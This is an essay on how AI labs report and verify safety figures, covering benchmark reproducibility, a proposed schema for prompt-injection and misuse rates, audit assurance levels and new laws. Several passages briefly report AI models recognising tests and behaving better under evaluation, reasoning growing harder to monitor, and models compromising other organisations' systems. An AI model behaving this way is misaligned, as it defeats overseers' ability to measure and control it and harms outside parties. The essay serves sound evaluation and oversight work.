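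One study checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat it. For an ordinary benchmark, it looked only for the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. For agents, it also looked for the software that ran the agent, its procedure and its limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. Even the other 3.5% may be hard to repeat exactly, because the check left out details such as the hardware.

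The database had results from both a developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For those pairs, the third parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

A detail that is missing from the database may still be in the original report, though. This matters most for another of the study's findings, that the median benchmark had only three of the schema's 28 fields (10.7%) filled in. Most fields come from descriptive cards that a separate project generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and those without were 11% complete. The median is therefore low mostly because the typical benchmark has no card yet, and it is a poor measure of how well creators documented their benchmarks.

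The study also found that 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had only one reporter, so nobody could check the score against another source. Where several organizations had scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). The open model QwQ-32B, for example, scored 76.4% on a knowledge test called MMLU-Pro according to one source, 70.4% according to another and 12.0% according to a third. The third score is so much lower that its source must have run or scored the test differently.

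The study also reports that only 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters had a gap above the threshold, so it doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable. There are about 900 such pairs, presumably including many whose scores use different metrics and can't be compared directly. Some gaps may also be errors caused by the software matching two different tests as one. When the researchers checked a sample of 200 benchmark names, the software had identified 77.4% of them correctly.

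### A path for every score

"GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" is ambiguous because several tests and collections share the name MATH. Reuel and colleagues instead give each score a path with up to five levels.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that someone publishes together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
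| Split | A part of that test | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Safety figures need such a path just as much. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported results from "the Gray Swan benchmark", but a full path would have specified the version (July or September), the setting (computer use or coding), and the number of attempts allowed (one or 15).

The website then shows four signals with each score:

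- Reproducibility: whether the basic settings are there.
- Reporting completeness: how much of the 28-field schema someone has filled in for the benchmark.
- Provenance: who reported the score, whether anyone else did, and what risks the benchmark is known to carry.
- Comparability: whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% of the scale, either between organizations or between set-ups.

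The simple 5% threshold suits safety rates badly. It can be too strict for small tests. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two identical runs will differ by more than five points about a third of the time. The threshold is also much too lenient for rare failures. The eighteenfold rise in successful attacks on OpenAI's connectors was only 3.5% of the scale, so the website wouldn't flag it. A safety schema should instead measure a gap against its margin of error.

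The study's main limitation for our purposes is that it covers public benchmarks, while many of the figures in system cards come from private tests. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of its results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agentic ones. The safety figure leaves out tests such as Anthropic's browser test and OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, for which the developer is the only possible source unless it gives someone else access.

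### What three existing formats record

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared repository that supplies much of the data behind Evaluation Cards. Each record covers one test run and includes who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores, and whether a lower score is better. Testers can also attach every prompt and answer.

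Batzner and colleagues show that small differences in method can change a score a lot. For example, two groups reported 63.7 and 48.8 for the same LLaMA model on the same knowledge test because they had used different testing software. In another case, the researchers measured how well Llama 2 predicts text and got 5.47 when they averaged the total error per token (a word or part of a word) and 8.79 when they averaged the same total per word.

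Individual answers help explain such gaps. When Batzner and colleagues repeated some published tests, they found that a model's official scores on one test were zero because its recorded answers were blank. The model gave real answers when they ran it themselves. A reader who had only the average score would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

Other formats focus on the testers or on one type of risk. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) proposes a checklist for the context of an evaluation, including who the testers were, who paid them and what access they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out the standard for chemical and biological tests that Reed and colleagues later applied to three model reports.

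| Format | Covers | Main strength | Main gap for safety rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every Eval Ever | One test run | Settings, score direction, individual answers | No field of its own for safeguards or for the attacker |
| Audit Cards | One evaluation report | Testers' identity, access, pay and independence | No fixed format for the numbers |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks in a model report | Elicitation, human baselines, effect on the verdict | Not designed for attacks or misbehaviour by agents |

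Every Eval Ever is the only one of the three that a computer can easily search, but people often leave its fields empty. On average across 31 source formats, 23% of results include the temperature and 27% include the platform that ran the model. If each result counts equally instead of each format, the platform is unknown for more than 98% of results, because the largest sources rarely report it.

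Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, using a scale from 0 (not reported) to 2 (fully reported). The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, but 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. These scores measure only disclosure, so a report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

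### A minimum schema for a safety rate

A safety schema can borrow from all three formats and still be short. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and document its metrics, data and procedure. The eleven fields below make this advice specific, and each guards against a mistake that readers of system cards can easily make today.

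| Field | What the developer enters | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property and definition of failure | The event it counts, with a rule for partial cases | Comparing help with a harmful request to a breach of company policy |
| Exact model version | Name, date, reasoning setting and any special training | Applying one variant's result to another |
| Safeguards | Each protection and system prompt, on or off | Crediting the model with a classifier's work |
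| Source and selection of test items | Where they came from, and the rule for keeping them | Taking a failure rate on hard cases for an everyday one |
| Attacker and attempt budget | Who or what attacked, which model they practised on, and tries per scenario | Mistaking a weak attack for a strong model |
| Grader and its error rate | Person, program or AI model, with false alarms and misses | Blaming the model for grading errors |
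| Treatment of refusals | How many there were and how they affect the score | Seeing a gap that comes only from the scoring rule |
| Numerator and denominator | Both counts, the unit, and results for each scenario | Comparing rates per attempt with rates per scenario |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error and how the developer calculated it | Taking noise for progress |
| Closeness to training data | Whether the model trained on similar items or against the same attacker | Mistaking practice for general robustness |
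| Changes since the last report | What changed, with new results for an older model | Taking a new test for a new model |

The schema would have to record more than the model's name, including whether the tested version had reduced safety training. Anthropic tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with reduced safety training as the operator of a voter suppression campaign, and it met 73.3% of the success criteria. The fully trained version refused essentially from the start. Reporting 73.3% as the result for "Opus 4.8" would badly misdescribe the product.

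The schema would also have to include reasoning settings, because their effect can differ between tests. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, thinking raised the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%. In the coding test, it lowered the rate from 17.44% to 7.03%. Readers therefore can't use a standard adjustment to correct for a missing setting.

The choice of test items can change a rate by a factor of several hundred. In OpenAI's test of hard conversations about harassment, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses broke the company's policy. OpenAI estimated the rate for typical ChatGPT conversations at 0.056%, about 300 times lower. It calls the method behind this estimate experimental, but no plausible error in the method would explain a difference that large.

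Graders also make mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's test of hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow, and explained this in a footnote. A reader who missed the footnote would have concluded that the new model produced more hateful content.

Grading errors distort low failure rates the most. If t is the true failure rate, m is the share of real failures that the grader misses, and f is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly fails, then:

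measured rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Suppose that a grader misses nothing but wrongly fails 1% of acceptable responses. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% will have a measured rate of 1.5%, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% will have a measured rate of 1.1%. One model fails five times as often as the other, but they look nearly the same. A reader who knows m and f can reverse the calculation:

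t = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Developers can estimate both error rates by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) did a similar check on their two AI graders in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. The graders agreed with people about as often as the people agreed with each other.

Raw counts are useful because the size of an improvement can depend on the denominator. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual factual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. Both statements can be true because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. Readers could use the counts to calculate whichever rate they needed.

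### Filling in the form for two published figures

The next table applies the schema to the two prompt injection figures that buyers were most tempted to compare, using what each company published with its result.

| Field | Anthropic, Opus 4.8 in the browser | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 with connectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property and definition of failure | A hidden instruction succeeds; the attackers' goals are not listed | Resistance to instructions hidden in tool output; no rule for what counts as failure |
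| Exact model version | Opus 4.8, with and without thinking; no date or effort level | GPT-5.5; no date or reasoning setting |
| Safeguards | Results with and without; no list for the browser | Blank |
| Source and selection of test items | Professional red-teamers, 129 environments; no selection rule | "Known" attacks; no source or number |
| Attacker and attempt budget | People who practised on Opus 4.7; ten attempts per environment | A set of known attacks; no number of attempts |
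| Grader and its error rate | A program in each environment; no error rate | Blank |
| Treatment of refusals | Blank | Blank |
| Numerator and denominator | 31.5% of the injections viewed, or 0.5% with safeguards; no counts | Score of 0.963; no counts or unit |
| Uncertainty | Blank | Blank |
| Closeness to training data | Environments kept out of training | Blank |
| Changes since the last report | Harder environments and stronger attacks; new results for older models | New results for three older models; no word on changes to the test |

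By my count, Anthropic completes three fields, partly completes six and leaves two blank. OpenAI completes none, partly completes six and leaves five blank. A stricter or more generous reader might score a few fields differently, but Anthropic would still be well ahead.

The information Anthropic leaves out still matters. If an agent refuses to start a task, it never sees the hidden instruction, so the trial drops out of the denominator. A very cautious agent and a very capable one could then get similar rates for different reasons. The margin of error on the 31.5% figure is also unclear: about 2.5 points either way if the 1,290 possible attempts were independent, but as much as 8 points if attempts in the same environment tended to succeed or fail together. Readers need the results for each environment to know which is closer.

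OpenAI could probably easily fill in most of the fields it left blank, since it must know how many attacks it ran, which protections were on and how it scored the answers. Only the grader's error rate is likely to need new work. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat the surface they plan to use as untested until the supplier publishes a rate for it.

Even with two completed forms, these figures wouldn't be comparable, but a reader could see why by reading a few rows instead of searching a 244-page system card.

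### Could a standard form do more harm than good?

People might take a complete form as proof that a model is safe. Reuel and colleagues call this risk "safetywashing" and try to reduce it by giving no grades or pass marks, though they admit they can't fully prevent it. A small survey by Emmerson and colleagues suggests that the worry is justified. Of the 21 people who tried their website, which gives AI companies letter grades for risk, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent. The participants were a convenience sample and rated their own understanding, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but a warning in the small print probably isn't enough. A better format would show the blank fields next to the headline figure and never turn the number of completed fields into a score.

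A standard might also lead companies to train their models for the test. This is a strong objection to a fixed set of questions but a weaker one to a schema, which lets each company choose its own test provided it describes that test. The field on training data would reveal some of this training. But a company could still pick its easiest test and describe it perfectly, so a buyer couldn't use a schema alone to determine which of two companies' models is safer.

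To allow direct comparisons, companies could run a small common set of tests alongside their own. Emmerson and colleagues show that a shared set is feasible by running 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models. Models may have seen the published questions in training, so the researchers left the original versions out of the final scores. Instead, they reworded each item in four ways and also placed it in a simulated work situation. However, a human reviewer judged that only 83% of a sample of the new versions still tested the original harm.

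Even with a common core, developers would have to agree on how to combine results. Scores on the dashboard fell by 14 to 37 points when Emmerson and colleagues counted only each model's worst response to an item instead of its average. The worst of five responses will usually score below the average even if rewording the item has no effect. If a model responds safely 90% of the time, independently across five versions of an item, its average score is 90% but its worst-case score is 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Counting the worst of five responses is equivalent to allowing five attempts, so the schema should record an attempt budget of five.

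I think a common core of tests would work best if an independent body kept most of the items secret and replaced some in each round. The core should also stay small enough that companies keep running their own tests, because products differ and a company may find its most serious problems with tests that nobody else has thought of. If the core crowded out those tests, the figures would be more comparable but the models would be less well tested.

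Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for dangerous capabilities than for most safety rates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) divides information about biological safety tests into three levels. The industry group would publish details such as the models tested, the method of analysis, the main findings and the limitations, share in-depth methods and full threat models only within trusted networks, and keep private datasets and specific vulnerabilities confidential. Nearly all of the minimum schema fits the public level, because it needs counts and descriptions rather than the attacks themselves. In biology, some details about test items and elicitation might belong in the restricted level, in which case the developer could mark the field as withheld and give the reason. Staufer and colleagues likewise suggest redaction. A marked redaction is more informative than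 a blank because it shows that the information exists.

Tests also go out of date quickly, but a schema can last longer than any one test, because a new test still has a grader, an attacker and a denominator. Readers need a link between the old test and the new one. Anthropic provided one by reporting Opus 4.8's results on both the old and new versions of its browser test. Every developer that replaces a test could do the same with at least one model.

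The schema will also need to change. Batzner and colleagues add fields in new versions without rewriting old records, and they correct errors openly instead of overwriting them. Their software fills in records from the logs of three common testing programs, which could help with the most practical objection, that busy staff won't fill in another form. The software can't recover information that nobody logged, and companies can still leave out what they prefer not to disclose. They will probably need outside pressure to complete the less flattering fields.

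### A shared list of judgement calls

Some disagreements will remain even if every field is complete, because measurement cannot settle what "harmful" should mean. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that the EU's AI regulator keep a public list of the points in a model's development where companies have to make such judgements. Companies would explain what they decided at each point and why, but could still decide differently from one another. The regulator could then see which companies are consistent outliers and challenge their reasons.

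Martino Lena gives three examples. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its biological tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed a few days later to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

Of the three decisions, the minimum schema would capture only the one about refusals. The other two, about whether to release a model and who may test it, affect how much a buyer should trust a safety rate but aren't used to calculate it. This is a good reason to have both a form for the numbers and a list of the decisions around them.

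The list would have weaknesses. Someone has to decide which choices belong on it, and companies could justify their choices with stock phrases, as several platforms did when they filed vague reasons for their moderation decisions in the EU. Raw counts partly protect against this for scoring choices, because readers who reject a company's reasons can still apply their own scoring rule to the counts.

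## What would outside verification have to check?

A company can fill in every field of a reporting schema and still get some of them wrong. It might misconfigure a test, publish the best of several runs, or leave out a test that went badly. Researchers caught mistakes on EU platforms by comparing two public accounts of the same decisions. AI developers rarely publish two accounts of the same test, so outsiders would need access to the company's records or its models. They could use that access for four different jobs:

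- A log check confirms that a published figure matches the company's own records.
- A re-run repeats the company's test on the same model.
- A common test puts every company's model through one test under matching conditions.
- A claim check judges whether the company's definition suits the claim it makes with the figure.

Two companies' figures are comparable only if they come from the same test. The other checks still help a buyer who is considering only one product and wants to know whether its figures are right.

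| Job | Access needed | Faults it can find | Makes figures comparable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log check | Records of every run, including unpublished ones | Wrong sums, missing trials, selective reporting | No |
| Re-run | The test, its grader and the exact model version | Set-up errors and results that don't repeat | No |
| Common test | Every company's model in a matching set-up | Rankings that came only from different tests | Yes |
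| Claim check | Definitions, with sample items and answers | An accurate figure that doesn't support the claim | No, but it shows whether a comparison is worth making |

### Confirming a company's own figure

OpenAI reported that a monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of simulated coding tasks. To check that figure, an auditor would count the flags (34) and the tasks (54,218) in the logs and divide the first by the second. The auditor should also ask for the logs of any unpublished runs. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 4%, and a company runs the same 500-trial test five times. If it publishes only the lowest result, it will report about 3% on average. That figure will match the logs of the published run, so the auditor could detect the selection only by checking the logs of the other four.

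Checking reported scores against the test logs can't reveal a mistake in the test itself. OpenAI's first HealthBench scores for Astra came from a wrongly configured test, so they would presumably have matched the logs. An auditor who set up the test independently might have found the error before OpenAI published the scores.

A re-run may not detect a small understatement, though. Astra caused unintended outcomes in 3.4% of OpenAI's office tasks. If an auditor re-ran 500 such tasks and the true rate was 3.4%, chance alone could easily produce between 9 and 25 failures, or 1.8% to 5.0%. The auditor would detect a true rate of 10% but would probably miss one of 4.5%.

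An auditor is unlikely to have time to repeat every test. Suppose a system card has 40 tests, of which three have badly wrong results. An auditor who re-runs eight at random has about a 50% chance of picking at least one of the three. The chance rises to about 88% with 20 re-runs. The company shouldn't know in advance which tests the auditor will choose.

Finally, the auditor has to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving each model a statistical signature. For example, an auditor could record how often a model gives each possible answer to a fixed set of prompts, then check whether the public product answers in the same proportions. This would help distinguish versions that share a name, as has happened with "GPT-5.6 Sol".

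If Anthropic's 31.5% browser result and OpenAI's connector score of 0.963 both passed these checks, a buyer could trust both figures and still not know which model was more robust.

### Why a common test is different

A company's result depends on its model and on its test. If we simplify and treat the two effects as adding together, the gap between two companies is:

published gap = difference between the models + difference between the tests

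Log checks and re-runs confirm the left-hand side of this equation but can't separate the two terms on the right. When both models take the same test, the second term is zero.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this in 2025, when they assessed the safety of each other's systems. Brundage and colleagues call this and other recent efforts promising but early-stage. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Elon Musk proposed a larger version in September 2026, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would let rivals test their models before release.

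An invented example shows what an exchange can add. The table gives failure rates for two companies' models on both companies' tests.

| | Company A's test | Company B's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 4% | 18% |
| Model B | 10% | 12% |

Before the exchange, each company publishes only its own model's result on its own test. Model A fails 4% of the time and Model B fails 12%, so A looks three times safer. The two results added by the exchange show that each model fails less often than its rival on the test from its own developer. This could happen if each company had fixed the problems it found with its own test. The ranking then depends on which company's test we use, and a third party's test would be more informative than either.

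Rival developers have the skill to test each other's models well and a motive to look hard for failures. But they also have an interest in the result, and a company may not want a competitor to examine an unreleased product. These are good reasons to use a third party instead. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues for third-party measurement on the grounds that other high-stakes industries have already stopped letting companies measure themselves.

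Anyone can run the same test on released models through their public interfaces, but the tester doesn't know which safeguards are active, and the company receives every prompt and could later train on it. Each company could solve the safeguards problem by documenting its set-up and letting the tester switch safeguards on and off.

The second problem is harder because developers want to protect their systems while evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that can run the test on the model without letting either side copy the other's material.

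Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind AI evaluations in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot as using "cryptographically secure environments". The auditing organization AVERI worked on a DeepMind audit that used an enclave and took no payment for it, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had earlier tried a similar system from OpenMined, but as of January 2026 they had used it only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

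Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues for public, standardized tools and safety benchmarks that outsiders can interpret. Keeping test questions secret makes that kind of public accountability harder. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the scoring rule and retired questions, and keep the current questions secret.

Even a well-run common test can be unfair in two ways. First, the same prompts and tools may bring out more of one model's ability than another's, so testers measuring dangerous capabilities should also run each model in the set-up its developer recommends. Second, if one model recognizes tests more often, its good behaviour in them may be weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals as well as its answers. They could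 then look for signs that the model recognizes a test even when it doesn't write this down.

### Does the figure support the claim?

Checking a claim requires much less access than the other verification tasks. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, reduce it to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. They find that people often use results on GPQA, a respected science benchmark, to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety evaluations as scientific experiments and asks much the same questions about them.

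GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 on OpenAI's connector test supports the claim that it resisted most of a set of known attacks on connectors. The score only weakly supports the broader claim that GPT-5.5 resists prompt injection, because the test left out other surfaces and attackers who adapt. Even if a log check and a re-run both confirmed the score, the broader claim would still go too far.

Verifiers would also have to check what a shared test measures. If it measured only how often chatbots help with harmful requests, the rates would be comparable, but a parent couldn't use them to find out which chatbot encourages teenagers to depend on it. Even full access to the models wouldn't fix this, because the problem is the choice of what to measure.

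### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outside experts, with access to non-public information, verify companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time | Typical access | What it can find | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
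| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several model versions, with safeguards on and off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; incident records; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective use of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
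| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

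The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Suppose a company reports that its agent causes unintended outcomes in 3.4% of tasks. At AAL-1, the auditor might test the agent with a private set of tasks but would largely accept the company's account of its own test. At AAL-2, the auditor would look at logs, repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the audited model was the one in use.

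At AAL-3, the auditor would keep monitoring the model and the company, and the certification would weaken automatically after an important change. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that the company might cheat and would check that nobody had tampered with the hardware or the records. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

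Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

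They want auditors to examine the whole company because a finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. An auditor might check the flagship product and miss a riskier internal model. A company might change a filter or a system prompt after the audit. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe product, and strong security around the public product can hide weak protection of the model itself. System cards already include such cases. In a test of Fable 5.1, for example, most requests went to an older, less robust model.

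A higher assurance level doesn't make figures more comparable. If two companies use different tests, two AAL-4 audits would give great confidence in two figures that measure different things. A common test at AAL-1 would give less protection against cheating but would support a comparison. The paper says that auditors should be free to choose their own metrics instead of only validating the company's, so the audits it proposes could include a common test. A buyer should therefore ask both how deeply an auditor looked and whether the auditor ran the same test at other companies.

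### How far current checks go

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could use only the public versions of models, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and companies could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them. Each assessment also covered only one point in time, although companies often updated their products.

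Brundage and colleagues consider METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report one of the first AAL-1 audits. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. METR added that it didn't intend its work to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

Ten business days is short even for AAL-1, which typically takes at least a few weeks. METR's findings are still useful evidence about the model's abilities, and METR was open about their limits. But citing them as independent confirmation that Mythos 5.1 was below a threshold would go beyond what METR claimed.

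In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its own cyber tests supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the institute ran the models itself, this is stronger evidence than reviewing OpenAI's paperwork would provide. But the rating is on OpenAI's own scale, and the tests don't show how a Claude or Gemini model would perform.

Outsiders find it hardest to check incidents inside companies. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their models had compromised other organizations' systems, but writes that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. METR has since published an investigation of the OpenAI incident, which involved the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This shows that outsiders can examine an incident in some depth once they know about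 it and have the company's cooperation, but it doesn't help with incidents that a company never discloses.

### What the law requires

Several laws now require disclosure, and some provide for verification. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

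New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further on verification and will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

In the European Union, the AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own tests. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. In an article for AVERI, summarized by MINT Research, Carly Tryens argues that such rules require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

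| Law | Main route to verification | Common metric? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Government checks on company claims | Apparently none |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks and incident reports | Apparently none |
| Illinois's law | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Apparently none |
| EU AI Act | Demands for documents and the AI Office's own tests | Apparently none |

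None of these laws appears to prescribe a common metric for AI safety. The EU's rules for online platforms, by contrast, require every large platform to publish the same three rates. If auditors in Illinois check each company only against its own framework, two companies could both pass while using different tests, definitions and thresholds. The EU's testing power could help more with comparisons, because the AI Office could in principle run the same test on several companies' models and publish the results.

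Three bills in the US Congress would go further. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent verification organizations.

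SAFE offers the clearest route to a common test because one government body would set standards for every company and test companies against them. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, so its auditors could be checking each company against different promises.

Government testing doesn't automatically give buyers better information. Cato Institute (2026) objects that the White House's framework for evaluating new models keeps secret its criteria, its "trusted partners" and the reasons for its decisions. Outsiders can't check that process, even if the tests are excellent.

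### Is there enough to verify yet?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that plans for verification are further along than the evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, focuses mainly on the risk that people lose control of AI. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about this risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned to do well on alignment tests without becoming safer.

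Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists without a financial stake could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one. METR tried to follow this principle in its Hugging Face report, publishing a description of its methods but not its prompts or code.

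This argument is convincing for broad claims such as "the risk of losing control is low", because an auditor can't re-run a judgment that combines dozens of uncertain findings. It is weaker for the narrower figures in system cards. An auditor could check today whether 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks received a serious flag, or run the same prompt injection attacks on five companies' models. Companies could allow these checks before the science of AI risk matures.

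Brundage and colleagues disagree with Cotra more about secrecy than about evidence. They argue that public transparency can't be enough, because some information is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret, so the public would often rely on an auditor's conclusion. Cotra wants readers to rely on an evaluator's honesty but not on its scientific judgment. The two approaches are fairly compatible for safety rates, since a company could publish its counts and methods while an auditor inspects the private logs and test questions.

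Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how outside evaluations can produce useful results now that key companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. Access does not guarantee evidence, because an evaluator could spend months inside a company and attend every meeting without repeating a single test. To know what the access achieved, readers need a list of what the evaluator checked, what they took on trust and what the company refused to show.

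On December 3, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted deadlines under a White House agreement that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. They have until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that they have until January 31, 2027, to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review whether they are keeping to the agreement. The companies could therefore hire auditors before the standards are written.

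The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before they decide what the auditors should check. IT之家 also reports that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor. Auditors hired early could help write better standards, so the order isn't necessarily a mistake. But the agreement won't make the companies' figures comparable unless those standards include shared tests. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the same deadlines for auditors, control standards and reviews.

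### Are the evaluators independent enough?

An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid upsetting it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one expert says that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. As Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the field's independence.

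Auditors can also depend on developers for money. Financial auditors have failed badly in cases such as Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so their auditors could easily end up in this position. AVERI refuses cash from these companies and their executives, and METR worked unpaid on Mythos 5.2. This protects them from financial pressure, but unpaid work is hard to scale if a single AAL-2 audit costs $1 million.

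Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. People would wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. A separate body, whose standards the government approves, would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

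The proposal would also let an auditor draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. This could be especially useful when a safety figure is missing, because the auditor could at least report that the company refused to provide the records.

Independent evaluators also need a way to get companies to act on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's suggestions include measurement standards, ways to report failed safety checks outside the company, and a duty to fix the problems testers find.

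### The proposed industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed to write some of these standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026, that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and in late September the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

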